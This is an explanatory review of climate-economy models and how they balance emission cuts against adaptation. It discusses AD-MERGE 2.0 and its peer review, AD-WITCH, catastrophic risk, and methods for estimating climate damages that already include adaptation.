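Amirmoeini and colleagues published AD-MERGE 2.0 in September 2026. It adds adaptation to MERGE, a model from the 1990s that links the energy system to economic growth and the climate. The new version has 15 regions instead of nine and 36 energy technologies instead of 20. It covers six kinds of impact: coastal flooding, river flooding, health, labour productivity, energy demand and tourism.

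They ran five scenarios. The baseline has no new climate policy, and people ignore climate damage when they decide how much to emit. Two scenarios follow current policies, based on the International Energy Agency's projections, and two follow governments' announced pledges. Each pair has one run with no adaptation and one with optimal adaptation. "Climate costs" in the table are net damages, so they leave out the cost of cutting emissions.

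| Scenario | Warming in 2100 | Climate costs in 2100 (% of GDP) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, no adaptation | 3.6 °C | about 10 |
| Current policies, no adaptation | 2.3 °C | about 6.0 |
| Current policies, optimal adaptation | 2.4 °C | under 2 |
| Announced pledges, no adaptation | 2.0 °C | 5.2 |
| Announced pledges, optimal adaptation | 2.0 °C | under 2 |

Under current policies, adaptation lowers climate costs by more than 4 points, while moving to announced pledges lowers them by 0.8. This does not mean that adaptation is worth five times as much as mitigation, because the first figure covers all worthwhile adaptation, starting from none, while the second covers only an extra 0.3 °C of avoided warming. Current policies have already reduced warming by 1.3 °C and climate costs by 4 points.

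Amirmoeini and colleagues put the benefits of adaptation at three times its costs, but their totals for 2100 imply a higher ratio. Under current policies, gross damages are at least 6% of GDP, while adaptation costs and residual damages together are less than 2%. If adaptation cost 1%, residual damages would be below 1%, and adaptation would have avoided more than 5%, a ratio above five to one. A ratio of three would require adaptation to cost about 2% and leave almost no damage, yet they say that residual damages remain high, and Africa and India lose more than 3% of GDP even under the pledges. The threefold figure may be an average over the century, or only approximate.

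As in the older models, the planner at first spends more on proactive than on reactive adaptation, and later spends similar amounts on both. Optimal adaptation starts in 2020 and makes a large difference by 2030. In the first round of peer review, published on the journal's discussion site, EGUsphere, as *Final Response*, a referee doubted that anyone could build the necessary infrastructure so quickly and pointed out that some of these years have already passed.

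Amirmoeini and colleagues replied that the runs with and without adaptation are extremes that mark out a range, not forecasts of the near future. In the model, people can expand reactive measures within a single period, and even proactive investments bring some benefit within ten years. A warning system may work that quickly, but large flood defences can take longer.

### Why adaptation delays emission cuts

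Under current policies, optimal adaptation delays emission cuts by nearly two decades compared with no adaptation. Amirmoeini and colleagues describe the delay as temporary, but in 2100 renewables still supply a smaller share of primary energy with adaptation (32%) than without it (40%).

They offer two explanations. When they report emissions, they say adaptation reduces climate damage, which lowers the benefit of further emissions cuts. In their conclusion, they say investment in adaptation leaves less money for mitigation, which they call a crowd-out effect. They did not run the model in a way that separates these two explanations.

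The first explanation is probably more important. Since climate costs fall from about 6% of GDP to under 2%, adaptation must be preventing more than two thirds of gross damages in 2100. By the 1 − P rule, an emissions cut that prevents a dollar of gross damage in that year therefore saves people less than 33 cents. Adaptation takes less than 2% of GDP from other uses, which is small by comparison, and soon repays it through lower damages.

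The delay raises warming in 2100 only slightly, from 2.3 to 2.4 °C. One possible reason is that the runs with and without adaptation share the same policy assumptions, including a modest carbon price that lowers emissions in both. The announced-pledges runs show no delay because Amirmoeini and colleagues fixed emissions in advance to match the pledges.

As in AD-DICE, a world with no adaptation is an unrealistic starting point, so the comparison gives little evidence about what more adaptation funding would do today. It is a separate question whether the delay means that mitigation and adaptation are substitutes more generally. Amirmoeini and colleagues warn against using the result to justify postponing mitigation, because the result depends on everyone adapting optimally.

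### The new damage and adaptation estimates

The results depend on new estimates of damage and adaptation. De Bruin, Everett and Cassidy (2026) explain their methods for making these estimates in *Developing data-driven damage and adaptation functions for Integrated Assessment Models*. The Economic and Social Research Institute in Dublin released this working paper in July 2026, before any peer review. De Bruin and Everett also co-wrote the AD-MERGE 2.0 paper.

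They estimated each of the six impacts separately. For coastal flooding, they used a model that divides the world's coastline into about 12,000 segments and finds the cheapest response for each. For health, they took World Health Organization projections of deaths from climate change and valued each death at 200 times the region's GDP per person, a factor from 1992. They then added up the impacts for each region and fitted a curve relating total damage to global temperature.

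The resulting global curve is steeper than the one in the previous version of AD-MERGE. It lies between two curves from a 2017 review by Howard and Sterner, one including catastrophic damage and one excluding it. De Bruin and colleagues did not formally analyze the uncertainty.

In most regions the new curves are close to straight lines. The equation for Africa is:

GD/Y = 0.05T + 0.001T²

This gives gross damages of 5.1% of output at 1 °C of warming and 10.4% at 2 °C. In the first AD-DICE, global damages are much smaller at 1 °C but quadruple between 1 and 2 °C. Large damages at low warming make it more urgent to build stocks early, which helps explain why adaptation makes such a difference in AD-MERGE 2.0 by 2030.

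The equation for Africa is based only on temperature, so a warmer year always means a larger loss as a share of GDP. It therefore also misses a fall in the underlying estimates. On a medium emissions path, de Bruin and colleagues estimate that coastal flooding would cost Africa 3.6% of GDP in 2050 but only 0.9% in 2100, because the damage grows more slowly than the economy.

The adaptation estimates have a weaker basis than the damage estimates. According to EGUsphere, Amirmoeini and colleagues told the referees that they had detailed protection costs for coastal and river flooding, and also relied on other literature and expert judgement. For each region, they first estimated how much damage the best adaptation would avoid and what it would cost, then chose the β values that made the model reproduce those estimates. The large benefit of adaptation in the results is therefore mostly an input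 assumption, as it was in AD-DICE.

The six impacts leave out agriculture and extreme weather, and Amirmoeini and colleagues say this probably makes their damage figures too low. The omission also affects the balance between stock and flow adaptation, because it removes much of the modeled need for irrigation systems and storm warnings, which people have to build in advance.

### The referee's objection

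The second-round exchange in EGUsphere's *Referee #2's comments* centres on the referee's doubts about whether the modelled spending is realistic. The referee noted that β₁, which sets how much protection a region gets from its adaptation, ranges from 4 to 4,000 across regions and is 2,000 in Western Europe. A published study had already measured actual adaptation investment in the European Union and the United Kingdom from 2018 to 2022, so the authors could have checked whether the model's figure was roughly right.

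The size of β₁ is hard to interpret alone, because β₃ also affects total protection. Japan and South Korea have the highest β₁, at 4,000, but also the highest β₃. A comparison with the United States still supports the concern about Western Europe, because the two have similar values of β₃ but β₁ is five times as high in Western Europe. The same amounts of stock and flow adaptation therefore produce several times as much total protection there.

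The referee also objected that the model shows large benefits from adaptation in Africa and the rest of Asia, where the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) reports a widening gap between how much countries need to adapt and how much they do. Without some check against real data, the referee wrote, "it would be more scientifically honest not to include adaptation at all".

In reply, Amirmoeini and colleagues compared their adaptation costs for 2035 with UNEP's figures for modelled costs and finance needs in developing countries.

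| Region | AD-MERGE 2.0 ($bn a year) | UNEP modelled costs ($bn a year) | UNEP finance needs ($bn a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other Eurasia | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| Middle East | 12 | 35 | 23 |
| Central and Latin America | 16 | 50 | 34 |
| Other Asia | 41 | 180 | 253 |
| Africa | 48 | 38 | 51 |
| Total | 120 | 310 | 366 |

They argue that the ranking of regions matters more than the amounts, because UNEP includes agriculture, infrastructure and ecosystems and draws regional boundaries differently. The rankings are similar except for Other Asia. But five regions are too few for a demanding test, and the total in AD-MERGE 2.0 is about a third of UNEP's finance needs. Neither set of UNEP figures measures actual spending, so the comparison does not provide the check that the referee asked for.

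Amirmoeini and colleagues refused to make the European comparison. They said the investment data cover adaptation to extreme weather, which their model leaves out, and their flood estimates exclude extreme events. The working paper contradicts this last point. De Bruin and colleagues include storm-surge losses in their coastal damages, and their river estimates cover floods that occur only once in 100 years on average. The European data would therefore have overlapped with at least part of the model, enough for the rough check the referee wanted.

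## What moves the optimal split between cutting emissions and adapting?

The optimal share of gross damages avoided by adapting varies widely across published models. It averages a third in AD-DICE and is more than two thirds in 2100 in AD-MERGE 2.0. In AD-WITCH, the share in 2100 ranges from 27% to 66%, depending on the size of the damages and how much weight the planner gives the future.

### The optimal mix in AD-WITCH

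*Climate Policy and the Optimal Balance between Mitigation, Adaptation and Unavoided Damage* (Bosello, Carraro and De Cian, 2010) uses an early version of AD-WITCH that has adaptation research in place of adaptive capacity. In its standard case, a single planner controlling all 12 regions keeps emissions 15–19% below the no-policy level throughout the century, and the world warms by 3.0–3.4 °C. Adaptation spending starts late, rising from $2 billion in 2035 to $326 billion in 2060 and nearly $3 trillion in 2100.

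Over the century, the planner spends $73 trillion on adaptation and $4 trillion on mitigation. Adaptation takes about 95% of the money and avoids 34% of the damage, while mitigation avoids 10%, or about five times as much per dollar. These figures are averages, so they do not show that the next dollar should go to emissions cuts. They are also undiscounted, which makes mitigation look better than it would with discounting, because the planner pays for it decades before most of its benefits arrive.

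Bosello and colleagues then modeled each policy alone. Adaptation alone raises discounted world output by 1.26%, and mitigation alone raises it by 0.98%. But adaptation alone raises consumption by 0.49%, compared with 1.18% for mitigation alone, because adaptation takes far more investment and leaves people less to consume. Welfare in the model depends on consumption, so mitigation alone gives higher welfare than adaptation alone, the opposite of the ranking in AD-DICE.

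But avoided damage cannot explain the whole gain. Mitigation alone reduces damage by about 1% of output in 2100 and by much less before then, so the avoided damage should raise discounted output by well under 1%. The planner also coordinates energy research across regions, which probably explains part of the difference.

*An Analysis of Adaptation as a Response to Climate Change* (Bosello, Carraro and De Cian, 2009), a companion paper, gives benefit-cost ratios. The Copenhagen Consensus Center commissioned it as one of 21 papers on how the world could best spend up to $250 billion a year on global warming for ten years. In the standard case, adaptation returns $1.73 per dollar between 2010 and 2105. Adaptation and mitigation together return about $2, though the paper gives two figures for this case, $1.93 and $2.11. Adaptation would use little of the Center's hypothetical $2.5 trillion budget,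 since the planner spends only $0.7 trillion on it in the forty years to 2050 on the optimal path.

### Paying first and benefiting first

In AD-WITCH, the planner has to start paying for mitigation well before adaptation. This is compatible with the AD-DICE finding that adaptation has the larger net benefits until 2100 or later, because that finding is about when people benefit, not when the planner pays.

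A government that replaces a coal plant in 2030 pays that year, but most of the benefit may come after 2090. A household that buys an air conditioner in 2060 pays and benefits in the same year.

Bosello and colleagues favor spending on mitigation early because the carbon cycle responds slowly to emissions cuts, and because those cuts depend on research and on replacing power plants that last for decades. Adaptation takes effect within five years in their model, so the planner can wait to adapt until damage is large. The OECD working paper on AD-DICE and AD-RICE also recommends investing in mitigation in the short term, even though mitigation reduces damage only later.

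They do disagree about early benefits. The table shows how much damage mitigation and adaptation each avoid when the AD-WITCH planner uses both, as a percentage of the damage with no climate policy. The discount rate again applies to future well-being.

| Damages | Initial discount rate | Mitigation, 2050 | Adaptation, 2050 | Mitigation, 2100 | Adaptation, 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3% | 11 | 3 | 9 | 50 |
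| Standard | 0.1% | 31 | 3 | 45 | 27 |
| About double | 3% | 12 | 21 | 8 | 66 |
| About double | 0.1% | 32 | 17 | 47 | 35 |

In the standard case (the first row), mitigation avoids more damage than adaptation in 2050, whereas in AD-DICE adaptation avoids more from the start. The likely reason is that the first steps in adaptation cost almost nothing in AD-DICE, so people start adapting at once. In AD-WITCH, damage without any policy reaches $584 billion in 2035, yet the planner spends only $2 billion on adaptation and avoids almost none of the damage. Under the AD-DICE equations, people would avoid about a fifth of that damage if world output that year were about $90 trillion.

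Mitigation's early lead in AD-WITCH also depends on modest damages. If damages double and the discount rate stays at 3%, adaptation is well ahead by 2050. The published AD-WITCH results stop around 2100, so they can't be compared with other models' results for later years.

### The discount rate

A lower discount rate shifts the split towards mitigation in both models. At a constant discount rate of 3%, well-being a century from now counts for about 5% as much as well-being today, compared with about 90% at a rate of 0.1%. In AD-WITCH with standard damages, lowering the rate from 3% to 0.1% raises the share of damage in 2100 that mitigation avoids from 9% to 45%, and reduces the share that adaptation avoids from 50% to 27%.

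As the previous section showed, a low discount rate also favours sea walls over air conditioning. The planner therefore relies less on adaptation overall but builds more of it in advance.

With standard damages and the 0.1% discount rate, however, Bosello and colleagues find a lower benefit-cost ratio for adaptation and emissions cuts together ($1.10 per dollar) than for adaptation alone ($1.52). This is an exception to their general conclusion that the combination has the higher ratio, probably because the calculation ends in 2105. A planner who cares about later generations pays for many emissions cuts whose benefits arrive after that date, so the ratio includes their cost but leaves out much of their benefit.

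### The height and slope of damages

The effect of higher damages is less clear. In the OECD paper, a higher present value of damages favours mitigation. Bosello and colleagues summarise its AD-RICE results as showing that adaptation alone gives higher utility than mitigation alone when damages are low, but lower utility when they are high. In AD-WITCH, doubling damages mostly favours adaptation. With the 3% discount rate, adaptation's contribution in 2100 rises from 50% to 66%, while mitigation's falls from 9% to 8%.

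Part of the difference comes from when the extra damage occurs. Bosello and colleagues doubled damages at every date, including the next few decades, when emissions cuts have had little time to work. A lower discount rate or more late damage can also raise the present value of damages, and both favour mitigation. The type of adaptation matters too. AD-RICE, like the first AD-DICE, has only flow adaptation. AD-WITCH also has stock adaptation, whose lasting protection avoids more damage per dollar when damages are high.

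The two comparisons also measure different things. The OECD paper compares the welfare from mitigation alone with the welfare from adaptation alone, while the AD-WITCH figures are each one's share of the damage avoided when the planner uses both. Larger damages can make both mitigation and adaptation more valuable. In the AD-DICE equations, doubling gross damages at 2.3 °C raises the best protection level from 0.30 to 0.40, multiplies adaptation spending by 2.6, and makes an emissions cut worth about 1.7 times as much.

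The shape of the damage curve separately affects the split, because the best amount of adaptation depends on how high damages are, while the value of an emissions cut depends on how steeply they rise.

Suppose two models put gross damages at 4% of output at 3.6 °C. Damages rise in proportion to warming in model A and with the square of warming in model B. If the best protection level depends only on total damages, as in AD-DICE, people adapt equally in both models at 3.6 °C. But another tenth of a degree adds damage of 0.11% of output in model A and about 0.22% in model B, so preventing it is worth twice as much in model B.

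At 1.8 °C the damage curves in models A and B have the same slope, but damages are 2% of output in model A and 1% in model B. People in model A therefore adapt more at that temperature. People also adapt more in AD-MERGE 2.0, where the damage curves are nearly straight.

### How well adaptation works

By the 1 − P rule, an emissions cut that prevents a dollar of gross damages saves only 10 cents if adaptation would have avoided 90% of those damages.

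The early PAGE model assumed adaptation of about that strength. The model assumes people can tolerate a certain amount and speed of warming without loss. Adaptation raises both limits and reduces the harm beyond them. According to Bosello and colleagues, the default programme reduces impacts by 90% in the rich countries of the OECD and by 50% elsewhere. They put its cost at $3 trillion and the damage it avoids at about $35 trillion between 2000 and 2200. This return of roughly 12 to 1 is well below the 35 to 1 of the 1993 version but still several times the return in AD-DICE or AD-WITCH. With adaptation this cheap and effective, a planner has little reason to cut emissions.

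Bosello and colleagues assume much weaker adaptation in AD-WITCH, with large differences between regions. The table gives their values for 2.5 °C of warming, with the 1 − P rule applied in the last column.

| Region | Adaptation costs (% of GDP) | Residual damages (% of GDP) | Damage avoided by adapting (%) | Saving per dollar of gross damages prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle East and North Africa | 1.01 | 1.92 | 52 | $0.48 |
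| Western Europe | 0.38 | 1.20 | 26 | $0.74 |
| United States | 0.15 | 0.29 | 23 | $0.77 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 0.96 | 4.13 | 14 | $0.86 |
| South Asia | 0.66 | 4.85 | 8 | $0.92 |

South Asia and Sub-Saharan Africa have the largest damages and the least effective adaptation, so they gain the most from global emissions cuts. Adaptation also takes different forms in rich and poor countries. In the standard case, stocks such as sea walls make up 88% of adaptation spending in OECD countries, where much of the damage is to coasts and infrastructure. Elsewhere they make up 43%, because more of the damage is to farming and health, where people can respond as it happens.

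The regional values are uncertain. The studies that Bosello and colleagues drew on suggested that adaptation could avoid 19% of damage in South Asia, compared with 8% in their model. If the 8% refers to gross damages, South Asia in the model spends 0.66% of GDP to avoid a loss of about 0.4% of GDP. Some of that money may build defences for later decades, but the figures still look only roughly calibrated. Bosello and colleagues say they aimed to reproduce the ranking of regions, not the exact values. The OECD paper similarly describes its regional cost curves for AD-RICE as rough approximations.

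### Catastrophes that adaptation cannot reduce

Damages in these models rise smoothly with temperature. In AD-WITCH, such damages alone do not justify very deep emissions cuts. Bosello and colleagues find that even with larger damages, the optimal policy limits warming to 2.5 °C at best. The risk of a catastrophe, such as the collapse of an ice sheet, strengthens the case for mitigation.

*Choosing the optimal climate change policy in the presence of catastrophic risk* (Bosello, De Cian and Ferranna, 2012) adds a catastrophic event to the AD-WITCH model. The event's probability is zero if the temperature stays at its 2000 level, and rises with warming above that level. Only mitigation can lower this probability. Adaptation still reduces the ordinary, smooth damages.

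For example, suppose a catastrophe would destroy 25% of a year's output. An emissions cut that lowers that year's chance of catastrophe by one percentage point is worth 0.01 × 25%, or 0.25% of output. This ignores risk aversion, the extra weight people give to large losses because a dollar matters more to them when they are poor. AD-WITCH measures well-being by the logarithm of consumption per head, which raises the value to about 0.29%. For an 80% loss, the same adjustment doubles the value from 0.8% to 1.6%.

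Now suppose the same cut also lowers warming from 2.3 to 2.1 °C. In the AD-DICE equations, this reduces gross damages by 0.33% of output. People would have avoided some of that damage by adapting, so the cut saves them only 0.23%. With the 0.25% for the lower risk of catastrophe, the total is 0.48%, about double the 0.23%. Without adaptation, the total would be 0.58%. Adaptation therefore reduces the value of the cut by about 17%, compared with 30% when the risk of catastrophe is left out.

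Bosello and colleagues also find that including catastrophic risk in their model moves the optimal mix towards mitigation and makes the amount of mitigation less sensitive to changes in adaptation. Regions make substantial emission cuts even when each acts in its own interest. In the 2009 study, which had no catastrophic risk, regions acting alone left emissions almost at the no-policy level.

This result favours mitigation because of the assumption that adaptation does nothing about a catastrophe. Some measures, such as food reserves, might reduce the losses from one, and including them in the model would make the shift towards mitigation smaller. The size of the shift also depends on how quickly the probability of a catastrophe rises with warming, which is hard to estimate for events that nobody has observed.

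Bosello, De Cian and Ferranna conclude in *Catastrophic Risk, Precautionary Abatement, and Adaptation Transfers* (2015), a later version of the work, that precaution justifies mitigation more than smooth damages do. The 2010 paper had already suggested that governments first set an emissions target strict enough to guard against catastrophe, without considering adaptation, and then choose the best adaptation to the remaining warming. This is simpler than choosing both together. It loses little if avoiding catastrophe is the main reason for the target, but it could lead to excessive emissions cuts if the risk is small and adaptation works well.

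### Policies that respond to events

In most of these models, the planner decides at the start what to do for the whole century. A real government can adjust as it learns how fast the world is warming. *Improving the decision-making in DICE* (Carlino, Tavoni and Castelletti, 2021) replaces the fixed plan with "self-adaptive policies", rules for changing emissions cuts and adaptation as events unfold.

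Carlino and colleagues first confirmed that the two measures conflict. Recent work with DICE had found that the economically optimal policy was close to the Paris Agreement's 2 °C target, but when they added adaptation as a separate choice, a gap between the optimal policy and the target reappeared. The self-adaptive policies narrowed this gap by keeping average adaptation costs and climate damages low, which left more money for early emissions cuts. As a result, the world warmed less by 2100 at the same level of welfare.

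Waiting to adapt can save money because it lets people build only the defences they turn out to need. Suppose a town will need a $10 million wall if warming is fast and no wall if it is slow, and the two are equally likely. If the town must decide now and wants protection in either case, it spends $10 million, but if it can wait until it knows how fast warming will be, it spends $5 million on average. Waiting saves less when defences take decades to build, because the town may have to start before it knows.

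## Do climate damage estimates already assume adaptation?

To find the best split between mitigation and adaptation, a modeller has to start from gross damages, meaning the damage climate change would do if nobody adapted. Nobody can observe gross damages directly, because people do adapt. Economists estimate climate damage in several ways, each of which includes a different amount of adaptation, and a modeller who misjudges that amount will get the split wrong.

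### The "dumb farmer"

Many early studies of farming used crop models, which simulate how a plant grows in a given soil and climate. Researchers raised the simulated temperature and recorded the fall in yield. Mendelsohn, Nordhaus and Shaw (1994) argued in *The Impact of Global Warming on Agriculture* that such studies overstate losses, a bias known as the "dumb-farmer scenario". Most assumed that farmers would respond very little as the climate changed. Others allowed limited changes in fertiliser, irrigation or crop variety. None let farmers switch to completely new crops, turn fields into pasture or sell the land for housing.

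Suppose a farmer uses seed that suits today's climate. Each degree of warming lowers profit by $40 a hectare even if the farmer switches to the best seed for the new temperature. Keeping the old seed adds a loss that grows with the square of the warming, from $20 a hectare at one degree to $180 at three.

| Warming | Loss with today's seed ($ per hectare) | Loss with the best seed ($ per hectare) |
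|---|---|---|
| 0.1 °C | 4.20 | 4.00 |
| 1 °C | 60 | 40 |
| 3 °C | 300 | 120 |

A researcher who assumes the farmer keeps planting the same seed would estimate a loss of $300 at 3 °C, two and a half times what a farmer who changes seed would lose.

The opposite error is to assume that farmers adjust fully, at once and for free. If the new seed requires different machinery and brings a few poor harvests while the farmer learns to grow it, the change might cost the equivalent of $60 a year. The true loss is then $180, not the estimated $120. People may also fail to act in time. According to *Efficient adaptation to climate change*, people will plausibly adapt after harm arrives, but it is less clear that many will do so beforehand. The paper adds that badly chosen adaptation can raise the total cost.

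In a model like DICE, which has no separate choice of adaptation, the planner cuts emissions too much with the $300 estimate and too little with the $120 estimate. Models with explicit adaptation, such as AD-DICE and AD-MERGE, start from gross damages, so the $300 dumb-farmer estimate is a suitable input for them even though it is a poor forecast.

Crop models can also include adaptation. Minoli, Jägermeyr and colleagues (2022), in *Global crop yields can be lifted by timely adaptation of growing periods*, studied what farmers could gain by adjusting growing periods as the climate changes. Before using results like these as gross damages, a modeller has to check which adaptations they already include.

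### Comparing land prices

Mendelsohn and colleagues proposed a different method, which they called Ricardian after the economist David Ricardo. A farm's price reflects the profits buyers expect from the land's best use. Farmers in warm places have already chosen crops and methods to suit the heat, so land prices there indicate what farmers in cooler places could earn if their climate became as warm.

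They compared almost 3,000 US counties, using a regression to separate the effects of temperature and rainfall on farm prices from those of soil, local income and population density. They then applied the result to a uniform warming of 5 °F (2.8 °C) with 8% more rain.

"The Impact of Global Warming on Agriculture: A Ricardian Analysis" estimated that warming would reduce the value of US farmland by $119–141 billion when counties with a large share of cropland were given more weight. That is equivalent to an annual loss of 4–5% of gross farm income, about a third of the loss found by earlier studies that simulated grain crops. When counties with high crop revenue were given more weight instead, warming raised land values by $20–35 billion, equivalent to an annual gain of about 1% of gross farm income.

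The second weighting gives more influence to irrigated land in the West and South, where farmers grow fruit, vegetables and cotton. Mendelsohn and colleagues left irrigation out of their main regressions because farmers choose it in response to the climate. They report that including irrigation raises the estimated value of irrigated land substantially but does not significantly change their findings.

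This does not fully answer the objection that land in a hot, dry county may be valuable because rivers and canals bring water from elsewhere. Warming would not bring Kansas the same water. If the regression attributes some of that water's value to the heat, it underestimates the loss from warming.

The method also leaves out the cost of moving from one climate to another. Quiggin and Horowitz (1999), in a comment also titled *The Impact of Global Warming on Agriculture*, describe it as comparing land rents before and after a one-time change in climate. But the climate keeps changing, so farmers may have to replace machinery, wells and orchards before they wear out, perhaps several times in a century. Land prices in California do not show what it would cost an Iowa farm to become more like a Californian one. Mendelsohn and colleagues also assume that farmers have fully adapted to the climate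 they already have.

They also leave out extra carbon dioxide's effect on crops, which can help them grow and would reduce the losses, and changes in world food prices, which could raise or lower the estimate.

Damage estimates based on land prices include the yearly running costs of adaptation, because land prices reflect profits after those costs. This makes them the closest estimates to net damages, but they leave out the cost of the transition to new practices, so a planner who relies on them will probably cut emissions too little.

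### Comparing hot and cool years

Researchers also compare each place with itself over time, measuring how much yields, deaths or incomes change in an unusually hot year. Soil, canals and distance to market stay the same from year to year, so they cannot distort this comparison the way they distort comparisons of land prices.

Weather studies include the irrigation and air conditioning that people already have, and quick responses such as extra watering, but they miss the changes people would make if they expected the heat to last. A farmer who has already planted wheat, for example, cannot switch to cotton when the summer turns hot. The studies therefore usually overstate the long-run loss. They can also understate it, because some emergency measures work only for a while. A farmer can pump extra groundwater in one dry year, but the well may run out if every year is dry.

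Burke and Emerick (2016), in *Adaptation to Climate Change*, used longer periods to detect slower responses. They compared changes in climate over two decades with changes in corn and soybean yields across US counties, some of which had warmed much more than others. If farmers had adapted well, slow warming would have harmed yields less than a hot year does. They found that adaptation had offset less than half of the short-run harm from extreme heat, and more likely none of it.

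This evidence seriously challenges the optimistic results of the land-price studies, but farmers may have been able to adapt more than they did. Those who did not notice the warming trend, or who expected it to reverse, had little reason to change crops. If farmers respond more strongly as the warming becomes obvious, estimates based on past behaviour will overstate future losses and lead a planner to cut emissions too much.

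### What small weather changes can reveal

Under some conditions, short-run responses to weather can be used to estimate the long-run effect of climate. In the seed example, a year that is 0.1 °C warmer costs the farmer $4.20 with the old seed, while a permanent warming of 0.1 °C costs $4.00 with the best seed. The costs are close because the old seed is still nearly right for the warmer climate, so switching saves only 20 cents.

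When people have already made the best choice, a small adjustment to that choice has almost no effect on how well off they are. Economists call this the envelope theorem. Hsiang (2016) used it in *Climate Econometrics* to argue that researchers can learn about climate from weather.

The argument also works for large changes if researchers build them up from small ones. Suppose the farmer changes seed after every 0.1 °C of warming. Each step costs $4.20 before the change of seed, so thirty steps add up to $126, close to the true long-run loss of $120. Smaller steps would bring the total closer. But a researcher who applies the old seed's response to all 3 °C of warming gets a loss of $300. To avoid this overestimate, researchers can measure the response to weather in places that already have different climates, using cool places for the early steps and hot places for the later ones.

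The argument fails when researchers measure something other than what people are trying to maximise. Farmers care about profit, not yield, and may accept a smaller harvest to save on water. Households weigh safety against the cost of air conditioning. To work out how much better off people are when heat deaths fall, researchers therefore need to subtract what households spent on protection.

It also fails when people have not already made the best choice. If a family would gain a great deal from an air conditioner but cannot borrow the money for one, even a small step towards buying it would benefit them substantially.

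Finally, a choice made one year can affect the next. A farmer who pumps groundwater this summer has less of it next summer, and an irrigation system pays off only if hot summers continue. Lemoine examined such links in 2018. Carleton, Jina and colleagues (2020) report in *Valuing the Global Mortality Consequences of Climate Change* that including these links raised his projected loss to US agriculture at the end of the century from 47% to 50%. The difference is small, but his calculation linked choices over only two periods, while a sea wall or a reservoir links choices over many more.

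### Measuring adaptation to heat and cold

Carleton and colleagues applied these ideas to deaths. They used death records from 40 countries with 38% of the world's population to estimate how daily temperature affects death rates in three age groups. Extreme cold and extreme heat both raise death rates, especially among people over 64. They then examined how the effect of temperature differs between rich and poor places and between hot and cool ones, and used these differences to predict death rates in 24,378 regions covering the world.

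The table shows their average projections for 2100 on a path with very high emissions.

| Assumption | Extra deaths per 100,000 people |
|---|---|
| Incomes and adaptation stay as they are | 221 |
| Incomes grow, but people do not adapt to the new climate | 104 |
| Incomes grow and people adapt | 73 |
| The same, plus the cost of adapting | 85 |

The last row shows the cost of adapting as the number of deaths that people would consider equally bad, about 12 per 100,000. An estimate that ignored both income growth and adaptation would overstate deaths by a factor of three, mostly because it ignored income growth.

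Carleton and colleagues inferred the cost of protection against heat from people's behaviour, because nobody has a list of everything people spend on it. For people over 64, a 30 °C day is about 15 times as deadly in Seattle as in Houston, where incomes are similar. Every home in Houston has air conditioning, compared with 27% in Seattle. But Houston has about 26 such days a year, while Seattle has about one every fifty years. Carleton and colleagues assume that people in Seattle could buy the same protection but don't, because it would cost them more than it is worth.

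As Seattle warms, protection from heat becomes worth buying. At each small step of warming, the last measure people adopt should cost about as much as the lives it saves are worth to them. Carleton and colleagues observe the benefit of each step in their data, use that benefit as the cost, and add up the steps. The total benefit can still exceed the total cost, because a measure that was barely worthwhile when people adopted it saves more lives as the heat increases.

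Adaptation in these estimates prevents 31 of the 104 deaths that remain after income growth, or 30%, and returns about 2.6 times its cost. The share prevented is close to the average protection level of a third in AD-DICE, and the return falls between the roughly 2 and 3.6 in the models discussed earlier. This is some of the better evidence that those models assume a reasonable amount of adaptation, though it covers only deaths from heat and cold, not floods or crops.

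The cost estimate is weaker than the estimate of deaths. It assumes that people choose well and can freely rent equipment such as air conditioners, without large upfront costs. If poor families go without air conditioning because they cannot borrow, a researcher using this method would wrongly conclude that it is not worth its price to them. Some regional results are also hard to reconcile with the assumption that people buy only worthwhile protection. In the United States, adaptation prevents about 2 deaths per 100,000 people but costs the equivalent of 10 deaths per 100,000. The estimated benefits come from comparing hot and cool places, and Carleton and colleagues describe these relationships as associations, not proof of cause.

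Even after adaptation, Carleton and colleagues value the mortality harm from warming at an average of 3.2% of world GDP in 2100 if emissions are high. The middle half of their simulations runs from a gain of 5.4% to a loss of 9.1%. With moderate emissions, the average falls to 0.6%. In three older IAMs (DICE, PAGE and FUND), damages from all causes, at the same warming as on the high-emissions path, are between about three quarters of the 3.2% figure and twice that figure. If Carleton and colleagues are right, a planner using the older models would cut emissions too little, despite the large benefits of adaptation.

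### Measuring adaptation on farms

Hultgren, Carleton, Delgado and colleagues (2025) applied a similar approach to crops in *Impacts of climate change on global agriculture accounting for adaptation*. They used records for six staples from 12,658 regions, which produce two thirds of the world's crop calories. The records cover 55 countries, and the team also analysed the costs of adaptation, according to Stanford's *Climate change cuts global crop yields even when farmers adapt*.

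Hultgren and colleagues estimate that each degree of global warming reduces world food production by 120 kilocalories per person per day, or 4.4% of recommended consumption. Even after farmers adapt, losses remain substantial for every staple except rice. Like Burke and Emerick's work, this makes it hard to argue that farmers can avoid nearly all the harm by changing what they grow.

Today's breadbaskets contribute most to the global crop loss, whereas the greatest harm from deaths falls on places that are already hot and poor. The breadbaskets have mild climates, and their farmers have adapted little so far. A likely reason is that they have had little cause to prepare for extreme heat. An economist who assumed the American Midwest was as well protected as hot farming regions would therefore overstate its preparedness and recommend too little mitigation.

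These losses are measured in calories and must be converted into economic damages before an IAM can use them. Farmers might respond to scarcity by planting more land, and higher food prices would shift some of the loss from farmers to consumers. A modeller has to estimate those effects separately.

### Counting the same protection twice

A modeller double counts adaptation by subtracting its benefits from damage estimates that already include them. De Bruin and colleagues avoided this in AD-DICE by first splitting DICE's damage figure.

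Their equations can show what would have happened if they had skipped this step. Suppose a modeller mistakes net damages at 2.3 °C of warming for gross damages and lets the planner adapt again, on the same cost curve:

| | Correct calculation | With double counting |
|---|---|---|
| Starting damages (% of output) | 1.86 | 1.46 |
| Best protection level | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Adaptation costs (% of output) | 0.16 | 0.11 |
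| Net damages (% of output) | 1.46 | 1.17 |

Net damages now appear a fifth smaller than they are. An emissions cut appears 28% less valuable than it is, and about 41% less valuable at 4 °C, so the planner cuts emissions too little.

A government that uses the result will spend too little on adaptation if it treats 0.11% of output as the whole budget, and too much if it adds the 0.11% to what people already spend. The faulty calculation implies that this extra money would avoid damage worth 0.40% of output, but it would actually avoid only 0.09%, less than it costs, because people have already taken the cheapest measures.

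The 2026 calibration of AD-MERGE 2.0 shows how easily the problem can arise. De Bruin and colleagues took their "gross" river-flood losses from a database that counts damage only where floods rise above existing dykes. This is reasonable if "gross" means losses without further adaptation, but the modeller then has to measure the benefit of new protection relative to those existing dykes too.

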